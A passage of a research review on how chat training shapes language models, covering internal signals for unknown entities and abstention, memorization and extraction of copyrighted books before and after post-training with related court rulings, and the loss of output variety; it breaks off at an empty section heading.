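For each token, every layer of a language model produces a list of numbers, 2,304 of them in Google's small Gemma 2 2B model. A pattern in this list, called a direction, can represent a concept. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for directions that indicate whether the model can recall facts about a name it has just read.

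They first tested what the base model knew. They took nearly 35,000 basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata, a public database, and had the model complete sentences about them, such as one naming a film's director. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two details right and as unknown if it got them all wrong, and discarded the rest.

To find candidate directions, they used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks the list of numbers into a sum of a few directions from a large fixed set. They then compared how often each direction was active on the last token of known and unknown names:

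separation score = share of known names with the direction active − share of unknown names with it active.

For the unknown-entity direction, they swapped the two shares. They judged each direction by its worst score among the four types of entity, to rule out directions that were active only for famous cities, for example. The best known-entity direction was active on "Michael Jordan", and the best unknown-entity direction was active on "Michael Joordan".

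The two directions often fail to separate known from unknown entities. On the titles of 283 songs released after the model's training data ended, the unknown-entity direction was active 53% of the time and the known-entity direction 6%. But neither direction's activity depended much on how predictable a token was, so the directions don't simply mark rare words.

### Strengthening each direction

Ferrando and colleagues then studied the chat version of Gemma 2, which Google had trained to decline some questions rather than fabricate an answer. They used a technique called steering, adding a large amount of one direction to the model's internal state at the end of the name and at the markers that close the user's turn.

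Strengthening the unknown-entity direction made the model abstain on almost all of 100 questions about unknown entities, and could make it decline a question about a famous basketball player. Strengthening the known-entity direction made abstention slightly rarer. The model normally declined when asked about a made-up player called Wilson Brown, but with this direction strengthened it invented an answer. Altering the weights so that no part of the network could write to the unknown-entity direction sharply reduced abstention.

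The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. In Llama, strengthening the known-entity direction didn't reduce abstention at all.

The sparse autoencoder learned its directions from the base model, yet they controlled abstention in the chat model. This suggests that chat training connected an existing signal to a new behaviour. Such a signal is useful to a base model, which can retrieve facts only about names it has learned. Consistent with this, steering towards "unknown" also made the parts of the network that retrieve facts attend less to the name, although in Gemma 2 9B the effect was hard to distinguish from that of a random direction.

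### What chat training adds

Other comparisons suggest that post-training does more than connect an existing signal. In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) searched for directions in the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B together and picked out those that mattered only in the chat version. These included directions for false information, personal questions and several kinds of refusal. They also showed that an earlier form of the method exaggerates such differences by labeling many concepts as new when the base model already has them. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) found that the direction for truthfulness was much the same before and after post-training, but the one for refusal was different.

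A model can also detect an invented name without declining the question. Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026), in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, gave the chat version of Gemma 2 2B 50 questions about invented things, such as the capital of Norlandia, and 50 about real ones. A simple classifier used the model's internal state at the fifth layer to separate the two groups perfectly. But when the team strengthened the average difference in internal state between the groups, the model fabricated more. Using a direction built from words that open cautious replies, such as "Unfortunately", instead cut fabrication from about 70% to 40%.

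Galeone and colleagues argue that this gap between detecting and declining comes from pretraining, because the angle between their detecting and refusing directions was almost identical in the base and chat models. This is weak evidence because they read both directions from the weights of the output layer, so the match mainly shows that post-training hardly changed that layer. Post-training could still have changed the connection in earlier layers.

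Each of these studies either compares a base model with a finished chat model or looks at a chat model alone, so they can't show what RLHF contributed. *AbstentionBench* (2025) tested successive training stages and found that RL with verifiable rewards reduced abstention, but it measured behaviour rather than internal states.

How much a model knows doesn't determine how often it abstains. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) compared three small chat models that answered 30% to 32% of questions correctly. On questions about events after their training data ended, Llama 3.2 3B abstained on 97.5% of those it didn't answer correctly, while Qwen3 1.7B abstained on only about a third. The models also differ in pretraining, but a difference this large is probably due in large part to how their developers trained them to reply.

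### Claude's default towards declining

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced this decision in more detail in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial chat model from Anthropic. They built a simplified copy of the network out of parts called features, many of which match a recognisable concept. They identified which features led to the first word of a reply, then tested their findings by changing those features in the real model.

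One test used the unfamiliar name Michael Batkin. Without the chat format, Claude completed "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "pickleball". In the chat format, it replied that it couldn't find a sports figure of that name. The weights were the same both times, so the difference came from the format, as it did in Šekrst's study of models' statements about consciousness.

Anthropic found that Claude declines to answer by default in the chat format, a result it called counter-intuitive. Features that are active in any chat switch on "can't answer" features, and an unfamiliar name, such as Batkin, makes these more active. When Claude is asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, features for known entities and known answers suppress the "can't answer" features, and Claude replies "Basketball". When Anthropic's researchers switched on the known-answer features for the same question about Batkin,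 Claude named an apparently random sport, sometimes chess.

This mechanism fails when Claude recognises a name but doesn't know the fact requested. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Claude named a famous one on image recognition that he didn't write. The known-entity features were only weakly active, but that was enough to hold back the "can't answer" group. Claude eventually declined when the team suppressed the known-entity features strongly. It declined without any intervention when asked the same about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher who co-wrote the study.

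The account is incomplete. The changes needed to alter Claude's replies were large compared with the features' normal activity, and switching on the unfamiliar-name features wasn't enough to make Claude decline the question about Jordan. Lindsey and colleagues say their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and they chose their examples from those successes.

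### The commit-abstain margin

In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied ten chat models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. They used three kinds of unanswerable questions: those with no definite answer, those about a passage that doesn't contain the answer, and those that need several documents, one of which is missing.

Before a model writes anything, it gives every possible first token a score. The team listed 17 tokens that begin an abstention, such as "Unfortunately" and "Unknown", and treated all others as the start of an answer. They then defined

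commit-abstain margin = highest score of an answering token − highest score of an abstaining token.

A positive margin means the model leans towards answering. On one unanswerable question, Qwen 3.5 4B had a margin of 3.25. The scores are logarithmic, so its best answering token was about 26 times as probable as its best abstaining one. In 97.6% of cases, the sign of the margin matched what the models then did.

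The margin separated answerable from unanswerable questions with a mean AUROC of 0.811, meaning that in a random pair of one answerable and one unanswerable question, the answerable one had the higher margin about 81% of the time. The margin wrongly favoured answering on 27% of the unanswerable questions, ranging from 11% for Qwen 3.5 9B to 41% for Gemma 3 4B. It also erred in the other direction, favouring abstention on 32% of the answerable questions.

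### An early push and a late correction

Nguyen and colleagues attached an adjustable dial to each part of the network to find which parts set the margin. They tuned the dials to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones. They then pushed all the dials towards fully on, and separately towards fully off, and kept the parts whose dials resisted. These parts, which they named the commit-abstain circuit, made up a median of 5.2% of each network.

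The parts of the model that favour answering tended to come earlier than those that favour abstaining. The margin in favour of answering grew through the first 80% of the layers, whether the model went on to answer or abstain. It then dropped sharply on the questions the model would decline. On the unanswerable questions it would answer, the drop came later and was too weak to make it abstain.

Amplifying the abstaining parts up to threefold cut wrongful answering by about a third but raised wrongful abstention from 32.0% to 41.5%. Even a thousandfold increase didn't eliminate wrongful answering. Removing the answering parts mostly turned abstentions into answers, instead of making the models more cautious as expected. It also made the margin much worse at separating answerable from unanswerable questions, so the answering parts evidently also carry much of the information about whether a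 question is answerable.

Some of that information never reaches the output. A small classifier that read the circuit's parts separately was right 81.4% of the time, compared with 69.2% for the sign of the margin. It also reduced wrongful abstention to 12.7%. A classifier given the same number of parts from elsewhere in the network did no better than the margin.

An early push to answer looks like the opposite of Claude's default towards declining, but differences in the questions may explain part of this. Batkin's name is unfamiliar, whereas a question about a passage with a missing fact can contain only familiar names, like the question about Karpathy. The studies also used different models and methods, and neither tested the other's questions.

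Pretraining might have produced the early push and post-training the late correction, but Nguyen and colleagues tested no base models, so their results can't confirm this or show which part, if any, RLHF created. They also didn't study wrong answers to questions that have an answer, such as an invented birthday for a real person.

### Does the model normally use these directions?

Steering shows that a direction can change a model's behaviour, but the model may not use that direction when it isn't being steered. Strong enough steering can disturb parts of the network that the direction doesn't normally affect. In *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, Che and Li (2026) tested this objection on Ferrando's directions in the chat version of Gemma 2 2B.

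They first reproduced the steering effect. On 400 questions about unknown entities, strengthening the unknown-entity direction raised abstention from 33.0% to 79.0%. But steering had pushed the direction's activity to about 118, far above the 31.7 maximum they saw without steering. In a second test, they changed the direction's activity only at the last token of the name. Setting it to 15.5, a high but natural value, raised abstention from 37.0% to 38.5%, which could be chance. Setting it to 118 raised abstention to 49.0%.

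Gemma's accuracy was 11.2 percentage points higher when a question used an entity's common name, such as the game *Battlefield Play4Free*, than when it used a rare one, such as "BFP4F". Copying the model's whole internal state from the common name to the rare one recovered nearly all of the lost accuracy, but copying only the known-entity direction recovered none.

Che and Li also matched questions about known and unknown entities. Gemma abstained 27.7 points more often on the unknown ones, and Llama 3.1 8B 44.8 points more often. The team copied a direction's value from each unknown-entity question into its known-entity partner to see how much of this gap it reproduced, then did the reverse to see how much it removed. They tried Ferrando's directions and a simpler one, the average difference between the model's states for known and unknown names:

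| Direction | Model | Gap reproduced (%) | Gap removed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ferrando's unknown-entity direction | Gemma 2 2B | 12 | 7 |
| Ferrando's known-entity direction | Gemma 2 2B | 5 | 20 |
| Average difference | Gemma 2 2B | 27 | 61 |
| Average difference | Llama 3.1 8B | 89 | 7 |

None of the four results for Ferrando's directions was clearly different from zero. The method did detect a strong effect in another small model, where a set of features for singular and plural verbs scored about 95% on both measures.

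In Llama, the average difference was almost enough to produce abstention, but removing it changed little, perhaps because other parts of the network carry the same information. For the same reason, the low scores for Ferrando's directions don't prove that the model doesn't use them. But the low scores do make steering weak evidence that chat training connected abstention to these particular directions. The 61% for Gemma's average difference is better evidence that a familiarity signal normally affects abstention. However, Che and Li measured that direction in the chat model, so the result doesn't show that the base model already had it.

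## Long passages copied from training data: base and chat versions compared

A chat model can detect an invented name and still answer as if it were real, so its replies don't show everything the network has detected. Similarly, a model may be able to reproduce a page of a novel from its training data but never do so in ordinary use. This makes it hard to tell whether chat training removed the memorized page or only made the model less likely to produce it.

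### Stored text and extracted text

A model has memorised a passage if its weights store it, and the passage is extracted when the model outputs it. Extracting a long passage proves memorisation, because a model that can't look the text up has nowhere else to get it. Failing to extract a passage is much weaker evidence that the model hasn't memorised it. Cooper and colleagues could extract about 12.5% of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* from Llama 3.1 70B with 50-token prompts from the book, and nearly 80% with 800-token prompts. The weights were the same both times, so the shorter prompts had missed most of what the model had stored.

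The match has to be long enough to rule out chance. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (Cooper, 2026) gives the usual minimum as 50 tokens, or about 37 words. Two writers can easily produce the same five words in a row, but each further word multiplies the number of ways the sentence could have continued. The text also mustn't come from the prompt. If a user types the first line of a Harry Potter book and asks a chatbot to repeat it, the repetition isn't evidence that the line is stored in the model's weights.

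Cooper and colleagues checked their 50-token test by running it on text that the models could not have memorised, such as a novel published in 2025, after Llama 3.1's training. Apart from the copyright notice and some popular quotations, every passage in the novel had a probability below 10⁻¹³%, a trillionth of the 0.1% that the team required. They also tested Phi 4, a Microsoft model whose training data did not include whole copyrighted books. Phi 4 reproduced only widely quoted passages from Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*, such as verses from the King James Bible.

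### Why models store some books and not others

Repetition in the training data makes storage more likely. The seven largest models in the study had all memorised the same two parts of *Beloved*, and both parts contain famous lines that many websites repeat. Size matters too, since Llama 3.1 8B stored much less than the 70-billion-parameter version. But one large model can store nearly all of one book and almost nothing of another. The table gives the percentage of each book that the model would reproduce, in 50-token pieces, with a probability of at least 1% or at least 50%:

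| Model | *Harry Potter*, at least 1% | *Harry Potter*, at least 50% | *Sandman Slim*, at least 1% | *Sandman Slim*, at least 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.9 | 43.3 | 0.38 | 0.12 |
| Llama 1 65B | 25.5 | 4.4 | 0.27 | 0.10 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.40 | 0.08 | 0.34 | 0.26 |

All three models were trained on both books. *Sandman Slim* is by Richard Kadrey, one of the authors who sued Meta. At the higher threshold, the small Pythia model had stored slightly more of it than Llama 3.1 70B had.

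Developers' training choices also affect how much a model memorises. Llama 3.1 70B had memorised about 49% of *The Alchemist*, compared with 4% for DeepSeek's 67-billion-parameter model and 6% for Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B. Among Llama models of similar size, newer versions typically memorised more than older ones. Averages hide these differences. Llama 3.1 70B's extraction rate was only about 0.6% on randomly chosen passages from the collection of books that Meta used, even though it had memorised almost all of *1984*.

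### The same passages before and after chat training

In *ParaPO*, Chen, Brahman and colleagues (2025) compared a base model with its chat versions, which Cooper's team had not done. They tested Llama 3.1 8B and two models built from it with the Tülu 3 recipe, one after SFT and the finished one after DPO and RL with verifiable rewards.

The researchers gave each model the opening of a passage and compared its continuation with the original. For web text, the opening was 64 tokens and the continuation 32; for books, they were 200 and 50. The researchers found the longest sequence of tokens that occurred in the same order in both texts, allowing gaps, and divided its length by the length of the original continuation. They counted the passage as copied if the result was above 0.5.

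They also had the models write stories, poems and speeches, and measured what share of the 11-grams in them (runs of 11 words or tokens) occurred in the Pile, a large collection of text. Finally, they asked for the openings of out-of-copyright books and for the text of poems by title, to see whether the models could still quote when a user wanted a quotation. These are the results, in percent, with a last row for the extra training against copying that gives the paper its name:

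| Version | Web passages copied | Book passages copied | 11-grams found in the Pile | Requested quotations recalled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Base | 33.4 | 16.0 | 17.3 | 26.5 |
| After SFT | 22.1 | 1.8 | 15.0 | 30.0 |
| Finished Tülu 3 | 19.9 | 1.2 | 8.7 | 28.0 |
| Tülu 3 with ParaPO | 15.7 | 0.0 | 5.5 | 5.5 |

SFT accounts for most of the drop in copied passages between the base model and the finished Tülu 3: 11.3 of 13.5 points on web text and 14.2 of 14.8 on books. This stage trains the model to imitate demonstrations, without any human preferences or rewards. In creative writing, where the model was given no opening to continue, most of the drop came from the two later stages. Neither of them was RLHF with a reward model, so the table can't show the effect of RLHF.

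This test is looser than the 50-token standard because it requires only 17 matching tokens out of 32. It is therefore weak evidence about any single passage, but the same test applied to every version, so it is still useful for comparing them. A more serious problem is that chat models sometimes discuss a passage instead of continuing it, and so fail the test even if they still have the text memorized.

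### Whole books

In *Memorization*, Ma, Domingo and colleagues (2025) tested much larger models, the base and chat versions of Llama 3.1 70B, on nine books from Project Gutenberg, an archive of free e-books. They gave each model 500 tokens from a book at a time and compared the next 30 tokens it wrote with the next 30 in the book. Their main score was the number of distinct tokens found in both texts, divided by the number found in either.

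The base model's typical score was above 0.4 for five of the books, including a perfect 1 for *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*. It scored below 0.2 on the other four. Two of these were obscure, with two ratings or none on the review site Goodreads, and Project Gutenberg had added the other two after Llama's training data ended. Popularity doesn't perfectly predict copying, though, since *The First Book of Adam and Eve* was among the five high-scoring books with only 344 ratings.

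The chat version scored close to zero on all nine, including *Alice*. According to Ma and colleagues, Meta's post-training included measures against copying, so this result reflects more than ordinary chat training. They also put the chat model's prompts in the chat format and the base model's in plain text, so the format may explain some of the difference, as it did in Claude's replies about Michael Batkin.

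In a longer test, Ma and colleagues gave each model the first 500 tokens of a book and had it write the rest, using its own output as the next prompt. Llama 3 70B, an earlier base model, wrote out a close copy of *Alice* in full. The chat version of Llama 3.1 mostly did badly but, oddly, scored highest of the three models on the two books added after the training cutoff. Ma and colleagues suggest that chat training may bring out newer material.

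A simpler explanation is that these scores reflect shared vocabulary rather than memory. Any two long English texts have many words in common, and a model that writes varied prose for hundreds of pages will match more of them than one that starts repeating itself. Two other measures gave the same ranking, but ordinary phrasing also raises their scores somewhat.

### Training a model not to copy

*ParaPO* (paraphrase preference optimisation) uses DPO to train a model to paraphrase memorised text rather than reproduce it. Chen and colleagues gave the model the first 64 tokens of each of a million web documents and kept the 16,000 passages whose next 32 tokens it reproduced most closely. Llama 3.1 70B Instruct then paraphrased each passage. In every training pair, the paraphrase was the preferred answer and the original was the rejected one.

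None of the test passages appeared in this training, so the model must have learned something more general than avoiding 16,000 particular texts. ParaPO cut the base model's copying of books from 15.6% to 1.6%. The same training on random web passages, most of which the model had presumably not memorised, cut it only to 12.6%, and ordinary SFT on the paraphrases cut it to 11.8%. These results suggest that the model needed training on pairs of memorised and fresh texts, with a penalty on the memorised one. Chen and colleagues conclude that the network can internally distinguish memorised text from fresh text.

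Unlearning methods train a model to forget a chosen set of texts. When the team applied one to the book collection, copying of those books fell to zero, but copying from the web fell only from 33.4% to 28.3%. ParaPO reduced the web figure to 21.6%.

A model trained to avoid stored text also avoids it when the user wants it. In the finished Tülu 3, ParaPO cut the recall of requested quotations from 28.0% to 5.5%. To fix this, Chen and colleagues trained another version with two system prompts (standing instructions placed before a conversation). They marked the paraphrase as the preferred answer under "Copying: No" and the original under "Copying: Yes". They also mixed in ordinary preference data. When copying was allowed, this version recalled 27.5% of quotations and copied 16.1% of web passages. When copying was not allowed, it recalled 10.5% and copied 7.6%.

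### Erased or only less likely?

That model had the same weights under both system prompts, so the quotations it recalled under only one prompt were stored in those weights even when it didn't recall them.

The evidence that stored text also survives ordinary chat training is less direct. After SFT, Llama 3.1 8B copied almost no book passages, yet it recalled slightly more quotations on request than before. These results show that SFT didn't erase stored text in general, but they don't prove that the book passages survived, because the quotations came from different works and a chat model is better at understanding requests.

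A small change in probabilities can produce this pattern. Suppose a base model gives each of the next 50 tokens of a novel a probability of 98%. It will write out all 50 about 36% of the time. If chat training lowers each probability to 80%, the chance falls to 0.0014%, well under the 0.1% that Cooper and colleagues require, so the passage no longer counts as reproduced. But each token is still the most probable one at its position, so greedy decoding would still write out the passage exactly.

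Ma and colleagues, among others, have found that further fine-tuning can bring stored text back into a chat model's output, so chat training is very unlikely to have erased it. Researchers disagree about how much text comes back. The paper *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* reported that fine-tuned commercial models could reproduce up to 85–90% of a copyrighted book. In September 2026 Cooper, who led the study of 200 books, published a detailed criticism of that figure.

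The coverage figure is the share of a book's words that fall within some match of five or more words, pooled over a very large number of outputs. Cooper objects that five words is far too short to rule out chance, and that the prompts contained details of the passages, so a model could have rebuilt short phrases from the prompt. In 24 of the 243 tests, the reported coverage was between 20% and 51%, although no single output contained a run of more than 20 words from the tested passage. The researchers also didn't repeat the measurement on books published after the models' training, which would have shown how high coverage goes when a model can't have memorized the book.

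Cooper accepts that the longest matches, of up to about 460 words, are genuine, and thinks it very plausible that fine-tuning could reveal a lot of stored text. The criticism therefore leaves the basic finding in place, but without a reliable estimate of how much of a book a user could get. Cooper published the criticism partly because people planning copyright lawsuits had asked about using the paper as evidence.

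### What RLHF itself stores

Post-training can also make a model memorize more text, because this stage has its own training data. Some of that data is sensitive, since developers collect preferences from users. In *Measuring memorization in RLHF for code completion*, Pappu, Porter and colleagues (2024) traced what happens to the data from each stage of RLHF. They mainly used Gemini Nano-1, a Google model with 1.8 billion parameters, and about 6,500 short Python programs written by a larger Gemini model.

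They gave the trained model the start of a program and counted the program as memorised if the model's continuation was within 10% of the original, measured by the number of edits needed to turn one into the other. The program counted only if a control model that had not trained on it failed the same test, because there is often only one sensible way to finish a line of code.

The team put the same programs into training in different ways. The table gives the share that the final model had memorised:

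| Use of the programs | Model | Memorised (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Direct fine-tuning | Gemini Nano-1 | 17.6 |
| Training the reward model in RLHF | Gemini Nano-1 | 0.9 |
| Direct preference training | Gemma 2B | 18.2 |
| Direct preference training | Gemma 7B | 19.5 |

RLHF's figure is low because the reward model reads the programs but passes on only a single number for each answer the language model writes, and a number can carry very little of a program's text. Identity preference optimisation (IPO), the direct preference method in the table and a relative of DPO, trains the language model on the preferred text itself, so IPO models stored about as much as plainly fine-tuned ones. The IPO runs used different base models, which makes the comparison less exact, but the gap between IPO and RLHF is very large.

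The gap between RLHF and IPO was much smaller when the team planted invented file paths that looked like personal information, such as a folder with someone's full name. The model reproduced these paths in 50% of cases after direct fine-tuning, 0% after RLHF and 0.6% after IPO. Direct preference training such as IPO therefore doesn't always make a model memorize its training data.

The reinforcement learning stage uses only prompts. Even with a weak penalty for drifting from the starting model, the final model had memorised fewer than 0.5% of the prompts after 70 passes through them. The share stayed below 1% in tests with other data sets and the much larger Gemini Pro model.

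Pappu and colleagues also tested whether reinforcement learning removes text that a model has already memorised. Their test is the closest evidence on RLHF itself because it compares a model immediately before and after that stage. Of 319 programs memorised during fine-tuning, between 43% and 47% were still recoverable afterwards. The paper's abstract describes this as "the majority of cases", which slightly overstates the result for these programs. For the planted file paths, the result depended on the strength of the penalty. The model reproduced them 54.8% of the time before reinforcement learning. Afterwards, the rate was still 54.8% with a strong penalty of 0.5, but fell to 46.8% with 0.1 and 12.6% with 0.005.

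The penalty that keeps RLHF from producing strange text thus also preserves memorized text, because it keeps the model close to its starting point. Both experiments used text that a small model had learned during fine-tuning. A novel that a large model memorized from hundreds of copies during pretraining might be harder to remove.

### Does a model "store copies"?

Developers generally deny that a model contains its training data. Pappu's team at Google include a qualified version of this denial in their definition of memorisation. They say a model can produce near-copies of some examples, but they don't mean that it "contains" its data in the sense that anyone could retrieve an arbitrary piece without specialised software. This is consistent with Cooper and colleagues' finding that most books can't be recovered. In court, developers have claimed more broadly that a model holds no copies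 at all, and in November 2025 two courts reached opposite conclusions about that claim.

The photo agency Getty Images sued Stability AI in London over Stable Diffusion, a model that generates images. According to TechnoLlama's *Getty Images v Stability AI*, Stability argued that the model held only learned parameters. Mrs Justice Joanna Smith agreed in the High Court of Justice's *Getty Images (US) Inc & Ors v Stability AI Limited* (4 November 2025). She accepted that something intangible, such as a model, could in principle be an infringing copy. But she found that Stable Diffusion's weights were the product of patterns learned in training, and that the model "does not store any of those Copyright Works" (quoted by the European Audiovisual Observatory).

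Getty received permission to appeal on this point on 17 December 2025, according to the law firm CMS. Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions* gives November 2026 as the date of the Court of Appeal hearing.

A week after the London judgment, the Munich Regional Court ruled against OpenAI in a case brought by GEMA, which collects royalties for German musicians. ChatGPT had reproduced the lyrics of nine well-known German songs in response to simple prompts. OpenAI argued that its models don't store specific training data and only reflect what they learned from the data as a whole. The court held that the models had memorised the lyrics and that this was itself a reproduction under copyright law, even though the lyrics took the form of probabilities. The ruling was open to appeal.

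The same court went further in July 2026, in GEMA's case against Suno, whose AI model generates music. The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026) reports that the judges compared the model to a JPEG or MP3 file, which also discards some of the original but still counts as a copy.

Part of this disagreement is about facts. The Munich judges had lyrics that the model had produced, while Smith found that Stable Diffusion had never stored or reproduced Getty's pictures. Both findings could be right, because a model can store one work and not another. Cooper and colleagues make the same point about the United States, arguing that Llama 3.1 70B might legally be a derivative work of *Harry Potter*, though American courts have so far resisted that idea and a fair use defence might still apply. An author such as Kadrey would have a much weaker claim about the same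 model. This makes it hard to bring one lawsuit on behalf of all authors, as several plaintiffs have tried to do.

The rest of the disagreement is about what should count as a copy, which determines how much chat training can help a developer. If the weights are a copy, chat training doesn't help, even if the chat version never reproduces the book. The risk is greatest for companies that publish their weights, because every download could count as distributing a copy, and American law allows damages of up to $150,000 for each work. If only the output counts, a chat model that rarely copies carries much less legal risk than its base model, but some risk remains. According to Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion*, one of the advisers to the EU's top court thinks Google may be legally responsible if Gemini's answers infringe copyright, for example by reproducing news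 articles.

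## Shared phrases and loss of variety in everyday output

Chat models copy long passages much less often than base models do, but that doesn't make their ordinary prose more original. A story that copies no novel can still consist largely of phrases found on thousands of web pages, and it can be nearly the same story the model wrote for the last user who asked.

### The Creativity Index

Lu, Sclar and colleagues (2024), in *AI as Humanity's Salieri*, measured how much of a text someone could piece together from runs of words already on the web. For a minimum run length L, a word counts as unique if it belongs to no run of L or more words that also appears in RedPajama, a large collection of web pages. The Creativity Index adds up the share of unique words for each L from 5 to 12:

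index = unique share at L = 5 + unique share at L = 6 + … + unique share at L = 12.

If the only web match of five or more words in "The lighthouse keeper counted his spoons at the end of the day" is "at the end of the day", then half of the sentence's 12 words are unique at L = 5 and L = 6. All 12 are unique at each length from L = 7 to L = 12, so the index is 0.5 + 0.5 + 6 = 7, out of a possible 8.

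The team had models write a few paragraphs of a novel from a given first sentence, and compared base models from the GPT, Llama 2 and OLMo families with their chat versions. On average, the index was 30.1% lower for the chat models when only exact matches counted, and 8.9% lower when close paraphrases also counted. Published novelists scored 52.2% higher than the chat models on exact matches. Telling ChatGPT to be bold and original made no significant difference to its score.

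Lu and colleagues attribute the fall to RLHF. They suggest that the models learned a style people prefer, which made their wording less varied. The fall was much smaller when paraphrases were included, which fits this explanation because it suggests that the wording changed more than the content. But the chat models had also gone through SFT, and they could have learned a conventional style from demonstrations as easily as from ratings.

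Some kinds of bad writing also raise the index. A string of random words would score the full 8, so a base model scores higher when it garbles a sentence or wanders off the subject. Part of the 30.1% could therefore come from chat models making fewer of these mistakes.

### Web text in answers to ordinary requests

In *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models*, Aerni, Rando and colleagues (2024) looked for somewhat longer matches in the output of 11 chat models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google, including GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 405B. They gave the models 3,696 harmless prompts covering 15 tasks, such as short stories, travel blogs, tutorials and film reviews. They measured the share of each answer that fell within passages of at least 50 characters (about nine words) found word for word in 10 terabytes of web text.

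The average share of overlapping text ranged from about 7% for the Gemini models to just over 15% for Claude 3 Opus. Explanatory writing had at least three times as much overlap as creative writing, and encyclopedia articles averaged more than 27%. Rates were similar in real conversations with older chat models.

Some of these matches are stock phrases, such as "Just when we thought things couldn't get any worse", from Llama 3.1 8B. Others are distinctive, such as a fragment of GPT-4o's explanation of microwaves that appears on only a handful of web pages. To test whether memorization contributed, the team asked the models for news articles about events from before and after each model's training data ended. The overlap was almost twice as high for the earlier events, so common journalistic phrasing can't explain all of the overlap.

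Human writing overlapped with the web much less. The team collected stories, explanations and film reviews that people had posted after the models' training. In all three groups, the median text had no 50-character match, while the models' median overlap was as high as 7.5%. The human film reviews averaged above 7%, though, because some reviewers had plagiarised. Of 135 reviews with at least 80% overlap, 101 copied older reviews on the same site and 21 copied reviews from other sites.

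Long matches were rare. About 2.5% of the models' answers contained a copied stretch of 100 characters, and about 0.01% contained one of 1,000. Claude 3 Opus reproduced 1,170 characters of a Wikipedia article about black holes, and Claude 3 Haiku reproduced 1,024 characters of code from a tutorial on setting up a web server.

A system prompt against reproducing existing text reduced the average overlap from about 16% to 6% for the Llama models, and by at least 3 percentage points for GPT and Claude. Even then, a few answers contained copied stretches of 600 to 700 characters. Aerni and colleagues tested no base models, so their results don't establish whether post-training increased or reduced the overlap.

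### Asking the same thing many times

Variety is easier to compare before and after chat training, because the comparison requires only repeated answers to the same prompt. In *Creativity Has Left the Chat*, Mohammadi (2024) had the base and chat versions of Llama 2 7B each invent 100 customers, one at a time, and write their reviews of a coffee machine that connects to a smartwatch. The base model's customers ranged in age from under 10 to nearly 70. The chat model's customers were all between 28 and 35, nearly all were women, and many were named Emily or Samantha. Their reviews were almost uniformly positive and repeated phrases such as "highly recommend" and "this machine is a game changer".

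About 80% of the base model's customers were men, so they weren't a balanced sample of people either. But the chat model also had less variety on a simpler task, in which Mohammadi had each model complete "Grace Hopper was" 200 times. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average similarity in wording between two completions was 0.16 for the base model and 0.35 for the chat model, whose completions fell into four distinct groups.

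The chat model may write the same phrases more often because it has fewer likely tokens to choose from at each step. In a third test, Mohammadi measured the entropy of the five most likely next tokens, which is higher when the probability is spread more evenly among them. It averaged 1.48 bits for the base model and 0.96 for the chat model, roughly equivalent to choosing from 2.8 and 1.9 equally likely tokens.

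Mohammadi blames RLHF, but the comparison covers SFT as well.

### A correction about RLHF

An influential early argument had a more serious problem, because it was about a model that hadn't been trained with RLHF. In a 2022 essay, the writer known as Janus described how OpenAI's text-davinci-002 was oddly confident in particular answers and kept falling back into the same patterns, and blamed RLHF in the title. Many others had made the same error, which Janus corrected in *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse* after learning how the model was trained.

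According to a comment on the correction, OpenAI had trained text-davinci-002 with SFT on human demonstrations and on model outputs that raters had scored 7 out of 7. Its successor, text-davinci-003, was trained with RLHF. Janus still thought that RLHF caused the same behaviour in other models. The top-rated outputs came mostly from models that had already had some post-training, possibly including RLHF, so text-davinci-002 may have learned its narrow range of outputs from them. Even so, it became narrow without any reinforcement learning of its own.

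### Which stage removes variety

Newer models allow a better test. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, tested the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 after each stage of training. They sampled 16 answers to each prompt across 15 tasks and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. Olmo 3 comes in a Think version, which reasons before it answers, an Instruct version, which answers directly, and RL-Zero versions, which had only reinforcement learning. The table gives the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's variety:

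| Version | SFT | DPO | RL with verifiable rewards | Variety kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38 |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34 |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93 |

SFT caused the largest loss in both full versions. Karouzos and colleagues attribute much of this to the data, because all of Think's example answers came from just two other models, while Instruct's came from a wider range. The comparison is imperfect because Instruct's SFT started from Think's SFT model and restored some of the variety that model had lost. SFT doesn't always have this effect. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that a fine-tuned model can end up less or more varied than the text it is meant to imitate, depending on the model and the data.

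None of Olmo 3's training stages used a reward model trained on human ratings. On RLHF itself, Karouzos and colleagues cite Robert Kirk and colleagues, who found that RLHF reduces variety both among answers to the same prompt and across answers to different prompts.

Some of the loss of variety was an improvement. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, more than 90% of the loss came from wrong answers disappearing, but on IFEval, 83% of the loss remained among correct answers. The loss is harder to judge for stories, which lost over 60% of their variety, although an automatic judge rated the finished models' stories above the base model's more than 97% of the time.

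### Raters' taste for the familiar

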